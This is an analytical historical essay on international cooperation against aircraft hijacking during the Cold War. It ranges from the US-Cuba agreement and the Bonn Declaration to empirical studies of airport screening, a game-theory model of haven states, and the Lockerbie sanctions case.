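### Cooperation without the agreement

Accounts differ on whether the agreement formally survived. Kornbluh writes that the two governments continued it under President Carter and that it has remained in force since, while Hernández writes that it did not survive the bombing. The documents fit Hernández's account better, since Cuba gave proper notice and the original term would have ended in February 1978 without an express renewal. Kornbluh may be describing the two governments' practice, which continued after the notice expired.

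That practice was uneven. According to Hernández, Cuba went on punishing people who hijacked aircraft to its territory, while American courts were much more lenient with people who took Cuban boats and planes to Florida. He counts about ten aircraft and numerous vessels taken this way in the 1990s alone. Some of these hijackers had killed crew members, and some received a hero's welcome. His account reflects the Cuban view but is consistent with the American answer about the dinghies in 1976.

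American officials later became stricter, at least with hijackers of airliners. In 2003 hijackers took two Cuban airliners to Florida within two weeks. On the second, a man threatened to blow up the plane with what looked like grenades. Federal agents bound the passengers' hands with plastic handcuffs while processing them, according to press reports collected by the Amark Foundation. The American government also warned Cuba that it would regard any increase in hijackings to the United States as a threat to American national security. Cuba was under this pressure when a group tried to hijack a ferry in Havana that year, and it executed the hijackers.

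By then Cuba had joined the Hague Convention, but that treaty does not cover boats. It probably also did not cover the Cuban pilot who stole a crop-spraying plane in 2022 and flew it to the United States, though article one of the old memorandum would have covered him.

Hernández argues that an unwritten "common order" has kept the air and sea between the two countries fairly safe, and that migration agreements in 1984 and 1994 removed some of the reasons for hijacking. The governments restored diplomatic relations in 2015 and no longer needed the Swiss as intermediaries. OnCubaNews' *Cuba and U.S. exchange information to cooperate against terrorism* (2023) reported that their officials met in Havana on 27 and 28 April 2023 to discuss hijackings of aircraft and vessels. They agreed to hold more technical meetings, and the Cuban delegation formally objected that the United States still listed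 Cuba as a state sponsor of terrorism.

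## Whether the agreements were kept and whether hijackings fell

Cuba kept punishing hijackers after it ended its agreement with the United States, while other governments promised to punish them but did so lightly. Even strict punishment would not prove that an agreement worked, because hijackings could fall for other reasons, such as better airport security.

### Escapers in Western courts

West European courts were already convicting hijackers from Eastern Europe in 1970, and the sentences stayed short afterwards. In June 1972 a group of Czechoslovaks seized a small airliner on its way to Prague, shot the captain dead and landed near Weiden in West Germany. A court there convicted them, but none received more than seven years in prison.

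In 1978 the United States itself had to deal with an escaper from the Eastern bloc. On 30 August Hans Detlef Tiede, an East German, used a toy pistol to force a Polish airliner bound for East Berlin to land at Tempelhof, in the American sector of West Berlin. American officials convened a special court with a federal judge from New Jersey and a jury of West Berliners. The jury acquitted Tiede of hijacking but convicted him of taking a hostage, and the judge sentenced him to the time he had already served, about nine months.

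The trial satisfied the Hague Convention, but American judges were much harsher on people who hijacked American aircraft. According to Landes, the sentences of those convicted between 1972 and 1974 averaged almost thirty years. He also found that foreign courts gave hijackers of American aircraft significantly shorter sentences than American courts did, even after controlling for whether they had demanded money and how far the hijacking had progressed. Someone with no legal way out of Czechoslovakia may have been willing to spend a few years in a West German prison in order to emigrate.

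### Algeria and the ransoms of 1972

Algeria had not joined the Hague Convention when two groups of American hijackers arrived in the summer of 1972. The Black Panther Party, a Black American revolutionary group, had an office in Algiers. In June, Roger Holder and Catherine Kerkow reached the city on a Western Airlines aircraft with a ransom of $500,000. On 31 July, five adults travelling with three children hijacked a Delta airliner and took it to Algiers with $1 million.

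The Algerian government returned both aircraft and both ransoms to the airlines, but let the hijackers stay. By returning the money, it did more than the Tokyo Convention required, as Cuba did some years later when it returned the Southern Airways ransom. People now had less reason to hijack an aircraft to Algiers for money, but fugitives could still hope for shelter there.

Some of the hijackers later exposed themselves to prosecution by moving from Algeria to France, where police arrested four of the Delta group in 1976. One French court refused to extradite them to the United States, and another convicted them in 1978, six years after the hijacking. None received more than five years. France's only connection with the crime was that the suspects were living there, which is the situation the Hague Convention's rule on jurisdiction was written for.

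### Finland returns two men, and South Korea keeps six

In July 1977 two men seized a Soviet airliner flying from Petrozavodsk to Leningrad and tried to reach Sweden. The aircraft landed in Helsinki instead, where the hostages escaped and the men surrendered. Finland returned the hijackers to the Soviet Union within days, under a 1974 hijacking agreement between the two countries.

Finland was a democracy outside both alliances, with a long Soviet border and a policy of not provoking Moscow, so it had much more to lose than West Germany by sheltering Soviet hijackers. The case shows that a non-communist government could return people who had fled a communist one, but Finland's unusual position makes it weak evidence of what other governments would do.

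South Korea made a different choice in 1983, although it too wanted better relations with the hijackers' government. On 5 May, six people hijacked a Chinese airliner flying from Shenyang to Shanghai, wounded two of the crew and forced it to land at an American army base in Chuncheon. China and South Korea had fought on opposite sides in the Korean War and did not recognise each other. South Korea had diplomatic relations with the government in Taiwan, where the hijackers wanted to go.

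Within two days a Chinese delegation led by Shen Tu, head of China's civil aviation administration, flew to Seoul to negotiate directly. On 10 May the two sides signed a memorandum on the return of the passengers, crew and aircraft, and the document used both countries' official names. South Korea refused to hand over the hijackers. Its courts sentenced them to four to six years in prison, but the government released them in 1984 and let them go to Taiwan, where they received a hero's welcome.

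South Korea therefore obeyed the rule on prosecution but then removed most of the punishment. China got its citizens and aircraft back quickly but not the hijackers. Direct contact between the two countries continued after the dispute, although they did not establish diplomatic relations until 1992.

### The failure of sanctions in Rome, 1973

A government that sheltered hijackers risked complaints but no agreed penalty. The United States had wanted one since 1970, and in 1972 ICAO's council agreed to have a special subcommittee draft a convention on sanctions. At the same meeting, the council adopted an American proposal urging members to take strict security measures. According to JTA's *ICAO Acting on Sanctions Against Nations Harboring Air Pirates*, only the Soviet Union, Egypt, Lebanon and Tunisia voted against that proposal. The Soviet Union was evidently reluctant to support strict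 security measures as well as sanctions on its friends.

The American plan called for suspending air services to haven states. JTA reported that it might also include a secondary boycott, meaning action against those who kept dealing with these states. On 27 January 1973 ICAO's legal committee voted 38 to 8, with 11 abstentions, to ask the council to act on four proposals. The council then called an extraordinary assembly and a diplomatic conference, which met in Rome from 28 August to 21 September.

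Britain and Switzerland proposed amending the Chicago Convention so that members would deny overflying rights to the airlines of any state that did not act in line with the Hague and Montreal conventions. A government spokesman told the UK Parliament in 1978 that the assembly had rejected this by 39 votes to 25, with 18 abstentions. Opponents argued that only the UN Security Council could authorise collective sanctions. They also asked how a state could appeal, what would happen to multinational airlines, and how the rule would affect a country with no airline.

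These were real difficulties. A haven state without an airline, for example, would have lost nothing under the British and Swiss proposal. But leaving sanctions to the Security Council would not have been neutral, because each permanent member could have vetoed action against its friends.

The Soviet Union again pressed for hijackers to be sent home for trial, proposing a rule that favored extradition over prosecution in the country of landing. This time the United States supported it, but the proposal also failed. The two superpowers still disagreed about sanctions. Delegates adopted no amendment or new treaty, but they did adopt ICAO's *Resolution Concerning Unlawful Interference With Civil Aviation* (1973) by an overwhelming majority.

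### The Bonn Declaration, 1978

Five years later the G7 announced sanctions of its own. Its members, the United States, Canada, Japan, Britain, France, West Germany and Italy, met every year, mainly to discuss economic policy. At their summit in Bonn on 17 July 1978 they issued the *Statement on Air-Hijacking*, usually called the Bonn Declaration. If a country refused to extradite or prosecute hijackers, or did not return the aircraft, the seven would "take immediate action to cease all flights to that country". They would also start action to halt flights from it.

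The German historian Bernhard Blumenau (2016), in *The Group of 7 and International Terrorism*, traces the idea of a declaration to the Japanese prime minister, Takeo Fukuda. Other governments had criticised Japan for meeting the demands of hijackers who took one of its airliners in 1977 and eventually flew to Algeria. A declaration was an easy way to improve Japan's reputation. West Germany had its own reason to agree, because in October 1977 Palestinian hijackers had taken a Lufthansa airliner to Mogadishu to force the release of imprisoned German militants, and German commandos had stormed it.

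Together the seven countries carried about 70 per cent of airline passengers in the non-communist world, so they did not need the votes they had failed to win in Rome. President Carter later wrote that the threat was aimed at Libya and that Gaddafi stopped helping hijackers at once. Blumenau found no support for either claim in German, British or American archives.

Officials soon found gaps in the text. In *Questions Arising Out of the Bonn Statement on Air Hijacking* (1978), the British Foreign Office asked whether the G7 would act against a country that only refuelled a hijacked aircraft, whether the statement covered hijackings of other countries' aircraft, and what to do about a state that prosecuted a hijacker but gave him "an absurdly small sentence". The last question could easily have embarrassed G7 members once Tiede landed in West Berlin on a hijacked aircraft, six weeks after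 the summit.

The G7's *Press Release on Airhijacking* (June 1979) reported that the members had agreed on procedures and had not yet needed to use them. The first test came in March 1981, when hijackers of a Pakistani airliner found refuge in Afghanistan, whose government depended on Soviet troops. The G7 accused Afghanistan of a "flagrant breach" of the Hague Convention and proposed to suspend all flights unless it complied immediately (Reagan Library, 1981).

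Britain, France and West Germany then gave Afghanistan a year's notice that they would end their air agreements with it. Blumenau argues that the members realised how much legal, commercial and diplomatic harm the declaration could do them, and let it lapse. Afghanistan was about the easiest target available, since it had little air traffic and relations with its government were already bad. Even so, they could not cut off flights immediately without breaking their own air agreements.

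### Three measures in six weeks

American hijackings fell suddenly in 1973. Landes counted 124 from 1968 to 1972, one in 1973 and ten more by the autumn of 1976. The drop coincided with three measures. On 5 January airlines began searching all passengers and hand luggage for weapons. A month later the Federal Aviation Administration required local police at every passenger checkpoint, and on 15 February the United States and Cuba concluded their agreement.

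Searching every passenger was a large change. Koerner writes in *The Year of the Skyjacker* that in 1972 travellers could walk from the kerb to the gate without showing a boarding pass, and that airlines checked very few of them with metal detectors.

Researchers cannot tell from the dates alone which measure worked, because there were hardly any hijackings in all of 1973, too few to show whether the rate changed between one measure and the next. But the measures applied to different flights. Screening and police should have reduced hijackings from American airports whatever the destination, while the agreement should mainly have discouraged people who wanted to go to Cuba.

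### Landes's estimate

Landes assumed that would-be hijackers weigh what they hope to gain against the risk of being caught. He counted the hijackings in each quarter from 1961 to 1976 and measured the days and the number of flights between one hijacking and the next. He related these figures to the chance of capture, the chance of prison after capture and the usual sentence. About half the quarters had no hijackings, so he had to estimate the chance of capture for those quarters.

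All three risks reduced hijacking. The share of hijackers whom the authorities caught within a year had fallen to 15 per cent in 1968, but rose to 60 per cent by 1972. He calculated that a rate of 80 per cent from 1968 to 1972 would have prevented 68 to 78 American hijackings.

Some people thought hijacking was a fad that would have passed anyway. To test this, Landes used the number of hijackings in other countries to measure how fashionable the crime was. He estimated that if that number had halved, there would have been only 19 to 23 fewer American hijackings. The risks of capture and punishment in the United States had no significant effect on hijackings abroad, which makes it less likely that those risks just happened to rise as a worldwide fad faded.

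Landes used only data up to the end of 1972 to forecast how many hijackings would have occurred without screening if the chance of capture had stayed at its 1972 level. His forecasts were 41 to 60 higher than the 11 hijackings that occurred, although his summary gives the upper figure as 67. He attributed about 55 per cent of the reduction to the risk of being stopped before boarding and the rest to the greater risk of capture once a hijacking had begun.

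The Cuban agreement could have contributed only to the second part. Screening could also have contributed to that part, because it left more hijackers unarmed and easier to overpower. Only a quarter of hijackers were heading for Cuba in 1972. If that share had continued, about three quarters of the second part would have been unrelated to the agreement. On these figures, the agreement prevented at most five to seven hijackings in almost four years.

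This calculation probably understates Cuba's contribution, much of which may have come before the agreement. Hijackers had become less interested in going to Cuba since 1970, and Landes attributes this to news of how Cuba treated them, some of it from hijackers who had come home voluntarily.

Landes may also overstate the effect of screening. In late 1971 a man known as D. B. Cooper parachuted from an airliner with $200,000 and disappeared. Another seventeen people tried to copy him and all failed. A modification to aircraft doors also made jumping more dangerous, and Landes himself thought the poor odds had ended these attempts by the end of 1972. A forecast based on the worst years could easily include some hijackings that nobody would have attempted in 1973 even without screening.

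Screening was expensive. Landes put the net cost at $194 million up to the autumn of 1976, or between $3.2 million and $9.3 million for each hijacking prevented, not counting the time passengers spent waiting. But the United States could impose screening at its own airports without any other government's consent.

### The effects on different kinds of hijacker

Dugan and colleagues could compare more kinds of hijacking because they had data on 826 attempts worldwide between 1947 and 1985. They used a hazard model, which estimates how soon one attempt follows another and whether a policy lengthens the gap. They had to combine the three measures of early 1973 into one. The percentages below are their coefficients converted into changes in the rate of new attempts.

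| Attempts | Cases | Change after October 1970 | Further change after early February 1973 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From American airports | 265 | 39 per cent lower | 80 per cent lower |
| From other airports | 556 | No significant change | 48 per cent lower |
| Bound for Cuba | 272 | 34 per cent lower | 62 per cent lower |
| By terrorists | 123 | No significant change | No significant change |
| By others | 700 | No significant change | 63 per cent lower |

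Hijackings fell more at American airports than elsewhere, as one would expect if screening mattered most. An agreement between the United States and Cuba can explain little of the fall elsewhere. Other countries were also gradually installing metal detectors.

Cuba adopted its law against hijacking, Law 1226, in September 1969. Dugan and colleagues attribute the change after October 1970 to the law, but their figures probably reflect something that happened closer to that date. In autumn 1970, the United States put armed guards on selected flights, and Cuba returned a hijacker for the first time. Either could have discouraged people from hijacking aircraft to Cuba.

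Their figures on success are better evidence that Cuba had become stricter. They estimate that a hijacking to Cuba had an 86 per cent chance of succeeding before October 1970 and a 50 per cent chance afterwards. They count a hijacking as a failure if police arrest the hijacker on landing, so part of this drop may reflect Cuban arrests.

They conclude that the measures deterred ordinary hijackers but not terrorists. The evidence for this difference is weak. The rate of terrorist attempts also fell after early 1973, by about 47 per cent, but with only 123 cases the fall could have been due to chance. The gap between the two groups was also not statistically significant.

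### Imitation

If successful hijackings encourage others, stopping one may prevent several. In 1986 Robert Holden estimated how many further attempts each successful American hijacking between 1968 and 1972 had inspired, and how quickly they came. According to Dugan and colleagues, these attempts were of the same type as the success and usually followed within about two months. Imitation accounted for 53 per cent of attempts by people who wanted transport and 85 per cent of those by extortionists. Failed hijackings and hijackings abroad had no such effect.

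Dugan and colleagues also found that attempts became more frequent after several successes close together. The result was statistically significant worldwide and for flights from outside the United States, but not for American flights, where Holden had found imitation. They studied a much longer period than Holden did, and the effect may have been strongest in the years he chose.

They also report that attempts became less frequent after a cluster of hijackings, counting successes and failures together. Their table seems to show the reverse, since a longer gap before one attempt goes with a longer wait for the next. The finding about successes is more reliable, and it suggests that letting a hijacker go free in Havana or Algiers could encourage others to try.

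### United Nations resolutions and other kinds of attack

In *UN conventions, technology and retaliation in the fight against terrorism* (1990), the economists Walter Enders, Todd Sandler and Jon Cauley used records of international terrorism from 1968 to 1988 to check whether the number of incidents changed after a new policy. They found that metal detectors reduced hijackings but international agreements had no discernible effect. They argued that governments have an incentive to break such agreements. In another 1990 paper, they compared metal detectors with extra security at American embassies, tougher American laws and the 1986 air raid on Libya, and found metal detectors the most successful.

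For hijacking, the result on agreements covers just the United Nations resolutions of 1969 and 1970, which only made recommendations. The Hague Convention took effect in October 1971, but states joined it one by one over decades, so it has no single starting date for this kind of test. The records cover terrorism, so they leave out many hijackers who simply wanted to leave a country.

Enders and his colleagues found that metal detectors also led to an increase in other kinds of hostage-taking, which a count of hijackings would not include. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993), Enders and Sandler again found that terrorists substituted some kinds of attack for others.

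Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006), in *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies*, looked through more than 20,000 publications on terrorism and found only seven sufficiently rigorous evaluations outside medicine. They combined the results and estimated that airport screening prevented about six hijackings per period, usually three months, but was followed by about seven more attacks of other kinds. They warn that these averages are only illustrative. Several of the estimates come from the same economists using much the same data, so they don't independently confirm one another. CrimeSolutions, a database run by the US Justice Department, rates airport screening as "Promising" against hijacking based on this review.

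Researchers also disagree about whether longer prison sentences reduced hijacking. Landes concluded that they did, but Lum and colleagues read the version of his results that accounts for hijackings abroad as showing no clear effect. If Lum and colleagues are right, short sentences in Western Europe did less to encourage hijacking than haven states where hijackers expected not to be arrested.

### Hijackings to Cuba in the 1980s

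Hijackings from American airports rose again, to 20 in 1980 and 21 in 1983 by Dugan and colleagues' count, although screening was still in place. In August and September 1980, Cubans who had recently arrived in Florida and wanted to go home hijacked a series of airliners to Havana. Several threatened the crews with bottles of petrol, which metal detectors cannot detect.

On 18 September Cuba sent two hijackers back to the United States, where a court sentenced each to forty years in prison, and the wave ended. This is better evidence for the value of returning hijackers than anything from 1973, because no new security measure on the scale of universal screening began at the same time. But it is a single episode, and it did not deter people for long, since another series of hijackings to Cuba began in 1983.

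## Why rivals cooperated, and when they did not

Cuba sent two hijackers back to the United States in 1980, although no agreement obliged it to and no court would have punished it for keeping them. Governments in that position cooperate only if they expect cooperation to leave them better off. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, gives a simple way to work out when they would cooperate.

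### A model of two haven states

Suppose hijackers regularly cross between two hostile countries, A and B, in both directions. In each period, each government either shelters the hijackers who have arrived or returns them. A government that shelters them gains a benefit b, such as propaganda or the gratitude of exiles. Sheltering them also harms the other country by an amount c, which includes the danger to passengers, any ransom, and the further hijackings encouraged when one goes unpunished. The table gives the results for country A.

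| | B returns A's hijackers | B shelters A's hijackers |
|---|---|---|
| A returns B's hijackers | 0 | −c |
| A shelters B's hijackers | b | b − c |

A gains b by sheltering hijackers, whatever B does. B faces the same choice, so both shelter them and each ends up with b − c. If c is greater than b, both are worse off than if they had returned the hijackers.

Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times in early 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker later supplied the story about prisoners. The version here is also called a donation game, which *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* describes as a game where a player gives something up to benefit the other. Returning a hijacker is such a donation,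 because a government gives up b and spares its rival c.

The result changes when governments face this choice repeatedly. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight a government gives to the next period compared with the present one. δ is low if officials care mainly about the present or expect the hijackings to stop soon anyway. Suppose each government returns hijackers until the other shelters some, then shelters them forever. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* calls this the grim strategy.

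A government that keeps returning hijackers gets 0 in every period. One that breaks the arrangement gets b now and b − c in every later period, which is worth

b + δ(b − c) + δ²(b − c) + … = b + δ(b − c)/(1 − δ)

Keeping the arrangement is at least as good if this total is no greater than 0. Multiplying by 1 − δ gives b(1 − δ) + δ(b − c) ≤ 0, which simplifies to b − δc ≤ 0, or

δ ≥ b/c

A government that cheats gains b in every period from now on, but loses c in every period from the next one on. The threat to respond by sheltering hijackers permanently is credible, because once one government does so, the other does best by doing the same. It is also the harshest threat in this game, since a government can always get at least b − c per period by sheltering. If δ is below b/c, no threat about hijackers alone will keep both governments from cheating.

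Meeting the condition does not guarantee cooperation. Sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them at least what it could secure alone, a result known as the folk theorem and set out in *Repeated Games*, another teaching text. Sheltering each other's hijackers forever is one such outcome, so two governments might go on doing it for years even though both would prefer to stop.

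Cooperation also breaks down if both sides know which period will be the last. Neither has a reason to return hijackers in that period, so neither has anything to lose by cheating in the period before it, and so on back to the start. The 1973 agreement between the United States and Cuba was to last only five years, but the two governments could renew it and had no reason to think hijackings would end when it did.

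### Invented numbers for 1961 and 1972

The numbers below are invented, and only the ratio of b to c matters.

| Situation | b | c | Lowest δ that sustains mutual return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hijackings | 2 | 5 | 0.4 |
| Violent hijackings | 0.5 | 10 | 0.05 |
| Few losses and welcome refugees | 2 | 1 | None |

The last row describes the United States in 1961. It had suffered only a few hijackings, and it wanted to welcome the people arriving from Cuba, who opposed Castro. The United States got 2 − 1 = 1 in each period if both countries sheltered hijackers and 0 if both returned them, so a deal would have left it worse off however patient it was. Cuba made the offer because it had been losing aircraft for two years and had more to gain.

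By 1969 the first row fits the United States better. Hijackers were taking its airliners to Havana almost every week, so even a fairly impatient government would have wanted a deal. But the condition has to hold for both countries, and Cuba had very little to gain from an exchange limited to airliner hijackers.

The second row resembles the United States in late 1972, after the Southern Airways hijackers had shot a copilot and threatened a nuclear installation. Cuba's sheltering of hijackers was doing the United States more harm than before. The United States probably also gained less from sheltering Cubans, since so many had already come legally on the refugee airlift. Cuba gained nothing by protecting men like the Southern Airways hijackers. The agreement also covered boats and attacks by exiles, so Cuba had something to lose if it broke down.

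Invented numbers can be made to fit almost any outcome after the event. It is safer to check whether governments changed their minds when their own losses rose, and they did. Cuba asked for the return of hijackers in 1961, the United States did so in 1968 and the Soviet Union in 1970, each after hijackers had begun taking its own or its allies' aircraft.

The frequency of hijackings also mattered, because it affects δ. Suppose officials count a loss a year from now as 80 per cent of the same loss today. If hijackers arrive once every five years, δ is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, which is too low for the first row of the table. If they arrive every month, δ is about 0.98. Hijackings were rare in the mid-1960s, so governments had less reason to seek an agreement. They were losing little, and they might wait years for the other side to reciprocate.

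Officials may also be less patient than their countries should be. *On the optimal retaliation against terrorists* (Lee and Sandler, 1989) argues that politicians give too little weight to future benefits because they cannot sell them when they leave office. A minister who returns a hijacker annoys exiles today, but flights may not become safer until a successor is in office. On this view, a threshold of 0.4 could be harder to meet than it looks, while almost anyone could meet one of 0.05.

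### Why a useful agreement can take years

The model does not explain why the two governments took until 1973 to reach an agreement if both stood to gain by 1970. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) argues that states face two problems in sequence. They first have to choose among several possible agreements, which are all better than no agreement but which they rank differently. They then face a prisoner's dilemma over whether to keep the one they chose.

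A high δ makes an agreement easier to enforce but harder to reach, because each side will have to live with the terms for a long time and so has more reason to hold out for better ones. Negotiators also don't know the least that the other side would accept, and they can bluff about their own minimum.

Fearon's theory fits the exchanges between Washington and Havana after 1969. Castro refused any change to Cuba's law, and the Americans offered a draft with an asylum exception that they expected him to reject. Each side could wait without much danger while most hijackings ended with a safe landing and a free flight home. The Southern Airways hijacking made waiting dangerous, and the two governments settled within about three months. The theory does not predict how long a delay should last, so the case illustrates the argument more than it tests it.

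### Six conditions

The model treats hijackers as a given and assumes that governments can see what their rivals do with them. In the cases from the Cold War, cooperation between enemies seems to have depended on six conditions:

- both sides lose from the crime
- no government stands behind the perpetrators
- the rule defines the crime without considering its motive
- compliance is cheap, and the other side can see it
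- governments can keep the issue apart from their wider conflict
- someone can carry messages between them

The most important reason rivals cooperated was that hijackings hurt both sides. In late 1970, Irwin reported to Nixon that North Korea had held a South Korean airliner, its crew and several passengers for almost a year after a hijacking. Hijackers were not taking North Korean airliners to Seoul, so South Korea could not threaten to hold one in return. The United States had a different problem with Syria, which had let the hijackers of an American airliner go in 1969. Syria had made it clear that it would close its airspace if American flights to Damascus stopped. American airlines wanted to fly over Syria, and Pan American needed the route for its round-the-world service.

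Finland returned two hijackers to the Soviet Union in 1977, although it had not suffered a wave of hijackings itself. But Moscow could hurt Finland in many other ways. Fear of losses unrelated to hijacking can also keep a government cooperating, as long as its rival can inflict them.

A haven state can also try to avoid the losses by making a private deal with the attackers. Lee and Sandler call such a government a paid rider. While a free rider only enjoys the safety that other countries provide by fighting terrorists, a paid rider undermines that safety by giving terrorists refuge in exchange for a promise to attack elsewhere. Lee and Sandler cite the Reagan administration's accusation that Greece had such a tacit understanding with Arab groups. They say that others attributed similar behaviour to France, where a group demanding the release of three prisoners carried out bombings in February,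 March and September 1986.

These were accusations, and Lee and Sandler did not test their theory against data on havens. Still, the theory helps explain why governments found it easier to cooperate against solitary hijackers than against the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine. An organisation can promise to spare a country's airline and may be able to hold its members to it, whereas a fugitive who lands in Havana cannot promise that the next fugitive will leave Cuban aircraft alone.

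The condition about state sponsorship depends on whether governments believe a rival sent the attackers as much as on whether it did. In 1961 Washington and Havana each suspected the other of sending hijackers. By the end of 1968 a congressional committee had cleared Cuba, and the United States was offering to exchange hijackers. The agreement ended in 1976 because Castro believed the CIA had helped bomb a Cuban airliner, although the evidence did not establish this. In the model, a government gains a modest benefit b from sheltering an attacker it did not send. If it did send the attacker, b also includes keeping its secrets and protecting its officials, and could easily exceed any loss its rival can threaten.

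Leaving motive out of the definition helped governments agree on what counted as a breach. Under the grim strategy, both sides have to know when one of them has sheltered a hijacker. If that depends on whether he was a refugee or a criminal, enemies will nearly always disagree. Governments have negotiated for decades without agreeing on a general definition of terrorism, yet they agreed on one for hijacking at The Hague in less than three weeks. In their 1973 agreement, the United States and Cuba made an allowance for political motives, but not for anyone who had injured a person or extorted money, and outsiders can check whether a hijacker did either. The two countries had less success with small boats, and in 1976 they disagreed about whether taking a dinghy without using a weapon counted.

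Compliance was easiest, and most visible, when it meant returning an aircraft. Even Algeria did this in 1972, and the United States and Cuba had done it in 1961 while each kept the other's hijackers. Between 1962 and late 1970, hijackers took almost sixty American aircraft to Cuba, and according to Irwin no one died and no aircraft was lost on these flights. He also counted 21 hijackers who had left Cuba and were then returned to the United States or gave themselves up. American officials could therefore see that Cuba was behaving better than its speeches suggested.

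Returning a refugee was much harder for governments, and the Hague Convention made compliance easier by letting them prosecute him instead. But this also made compliance harder to observe, since prosecutors can drop a case for good reasons or bad ones.

Punishing haven states was expensive too. Irwin's committee found that in 1969 the United States sold Egypt $67 million of goods and bought $38 million, so an embargo could have hurt American exporters more than Egyptian ones. Egypt might also have retaliated against American oil companies. This is one reason threatening to stop returning hijackers was more useful than threatening sanctions, at least between countries that both had hijackers to return.

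Nixon could deal with Castro only because hijacking was kept separate from their other disputes. Guevara had tried to use hijacking as a way into wider talks in 1961, which made the Americans more suspicious. But separation also removes possible rewards, so Cuba could not win relief from the American embargo by treating hijackers severely. Finland's case shows that linking hijacking to other issues can produce compliance when one side is far stronger. Between governments that will not give way to each other, linking issues is more likely to start a quarrel about all of them.

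Rivals needed someone to carry messages between them, but this alone did little to produce an agreement. Swiss diplomats were already carrying notes between Washington and Havana in 1961, when the talks about returning hijackers failed. They were more useful in 1972, because by then both governments wanted an agreement and each needed to find out what the other would accept. Rivals could also negotiate without a permanent intermediary. China and South Korea had none in 1983, so the head of Chinese civil aviation flew to Seoul.

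### Could détente explain the agreements instead?

Perhaps the hijackings mattered less than the general improvement in Cold War relations. In *Aeroflot and Pan Am*, the historian Harris describes the direct air route between New York and Moscow, which opened in 1968 after years of high-level negotiation, as an early turn towards détente. Porat connects the agreement with Cuba to the same change, partly because Cuba was moving closer to Soviet foreign policy and away from promoting revolution in Latin America.

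Détente could have helped in two ways that fit the model. A government that wants better relations gains less from embarrassing its rival, which lowers b. It also expects to deal with that rival for longer, which raises δ. Cuba's wish for good relations with its neighbours probably reduced the value of sheltering hijackers.

Cooperation over hijacking followed the losses from hijacking more closely than the state of relations between rivals. Relations between Washington and Moscow improved after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and they set up a hotline, but neither government pressed for a duty to punish hijackers while hijackings were still rare. Some agreements also came without good relations. Nixon signed with Cuba on the understanding that nothing else between the two countries would change, and China negotiated with a South Korean government that it did not recognise. Cuba ended its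 agreement in 1976, even though its relations with Washington had warmed somewhat since 1973.

A more troublesome objection is that people remember the agreements and forget the times when enemies failed to agree. Irwin's 1970 memorandum helps test this objection because American officials wrote it before they knew which countries would change. They listed more than twenty governments that had been uncooperative or might become so, and sorted them into five groups. These ranged from states that had held American passengers or freed people who had destroyed American aircraft to allies such as Britain and Japan, which supported joint enforcement in theory but did not want to pay for it.

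The later record of those countries is mixed. Jordan soon joined the Hague Convention, and Cuba made its agreement with the United States less than three years later. North Korea did not join the convention until 1983, and Algeria did not join until 1995. Failure and half-hearted compliance were common. The memorandum also mentions a Frenchman who hijacked an American airliner to Beirut in January 1970. A Lebanese court sentenced him to three years in prison but reduced the sentence to the nine months he had already served.

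Even so, six conditions chosen with a dozen well-known cases in mind can easily fit those cases. A better test is a later case that lacked an important condition.

### Lockerbie

On 21 December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan American flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing all 259 people on board and 11 on the ground. In November 1991 British and American prosecutors charged two Libyans, and both the British and American governments treated the bombing as the work of the Libyan state.

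Libya and the United States were already in open conflict. In April 1986 American aircraft had bombed Tripoli and Benghazi in retaliation for an attack on a West Berlin discotheque, which the United States blamed on Libya. Lee and Sandler report at least 42 attacks, threats or hoaxes against American and British interests in the next two weeks, about five times the usual number. But Europe, which had 218 international terrorist incidents in the year before the raid, had only 156 in the year of the raid and 150 the year after, and Lee and Sandler concluded that the raid had probably done more good than harm. Their figures stop a year before the Lockerbie bombing. If Libya ordered that bombing, as the United States and Britain believed, their conclusion was premature.

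On 27 November 1991 Britain and the United States issued a joint declaration demanding that Libya surrender the suspects for trial, accept responsibility for the actions of its officials, disclose everything it knew about the crime and pay compensation. Libya refused to surrender the suspects. Its law, like that of many countries, did not allow it to extradite its own citizens, and under Article 7 of the Montreal Convention it could submit the case to its own prosecutors instead.

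Libya had a strong argument under the text of the convention, because the duty to extradite or prosecute applies in the same way whether the suspect is a stranger or one of the government's own intelligence officers. This rule makes sense if the country holding the suspect had nothing to do with the crime. If that country ordered the bombing, it would be investigating itself, and its prosecutors would have a strong incentive to find the evidence weak. Britain said that the suspects could not have an impartial trial in Libya. But an innocent Libyan government could have made the same argument as a guilty one, and nothing in the convention would help an outsider tell them apart.

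### The Security Council and the Court

Britain and the United States took the matter to the United Nations Security Council. Resolution 731, of 21 January 1992, urged Libya to respond fully to their demands but was not binding. In May a speaker in the House of Lords suggested that the two governments had gone to the Council because they feared losing under the Montreal Convention (Hansard, 1992). The speaker could not know their motives, but the fear would have been reasonable.

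On 3 March 1992 Libya filed separate cases against Britain and the United States at the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states. The court's *Questions of Interpretation and Application of the 1971 Montreal Convention* (1992) summarises the case against Britain. Libya asked the judges to declare that it had complied with the convention and that Britain had broken it, partly by failing to help with Libya's own criminal proceedings. It also asked for an immediate order to stop Britain from forcing it to surrender the two men while the case continued.

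The hearings ended on 28 March. Three days later, before the judges had decided, the Security Council passed Resolution 748. The Council found that Libya's failure to respond and to renounce terrorism threatened international peace. It ordered Libya to comply and imposed sanctions from 15 April, including bans on arms sales and on flights to and from Libya.

In 1970 Irwin told Nixon that binding sanctions over a hijacking were "little more than a theoretical possibility", partly because the Council was unlikely to call a hijacking a threat to peace and partly because any of the five permanent members could veto them. By 1992 the Soviet Union no longer existed, and Russia voted for the sanctions against Libya while China abstained. The bombing had also killed far more people than any hijacking of 1970. The sanctions were possible because none of the five was willing to protect Libya. The Council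 could not have imposed them if the suspects had worked for one of the five.

On 14 April, the day before the sanctions began, the judges refused Libya's request by 11 votes to 5. Article 103 of the United Nations Charter gives a member's duties under the Charter priority over its duties under other treaties, so the duty to carry out the Council's decision prevailed, at least for the time being, over any right Libya had under the Montreal Convention. The judges did not decide what that right was.

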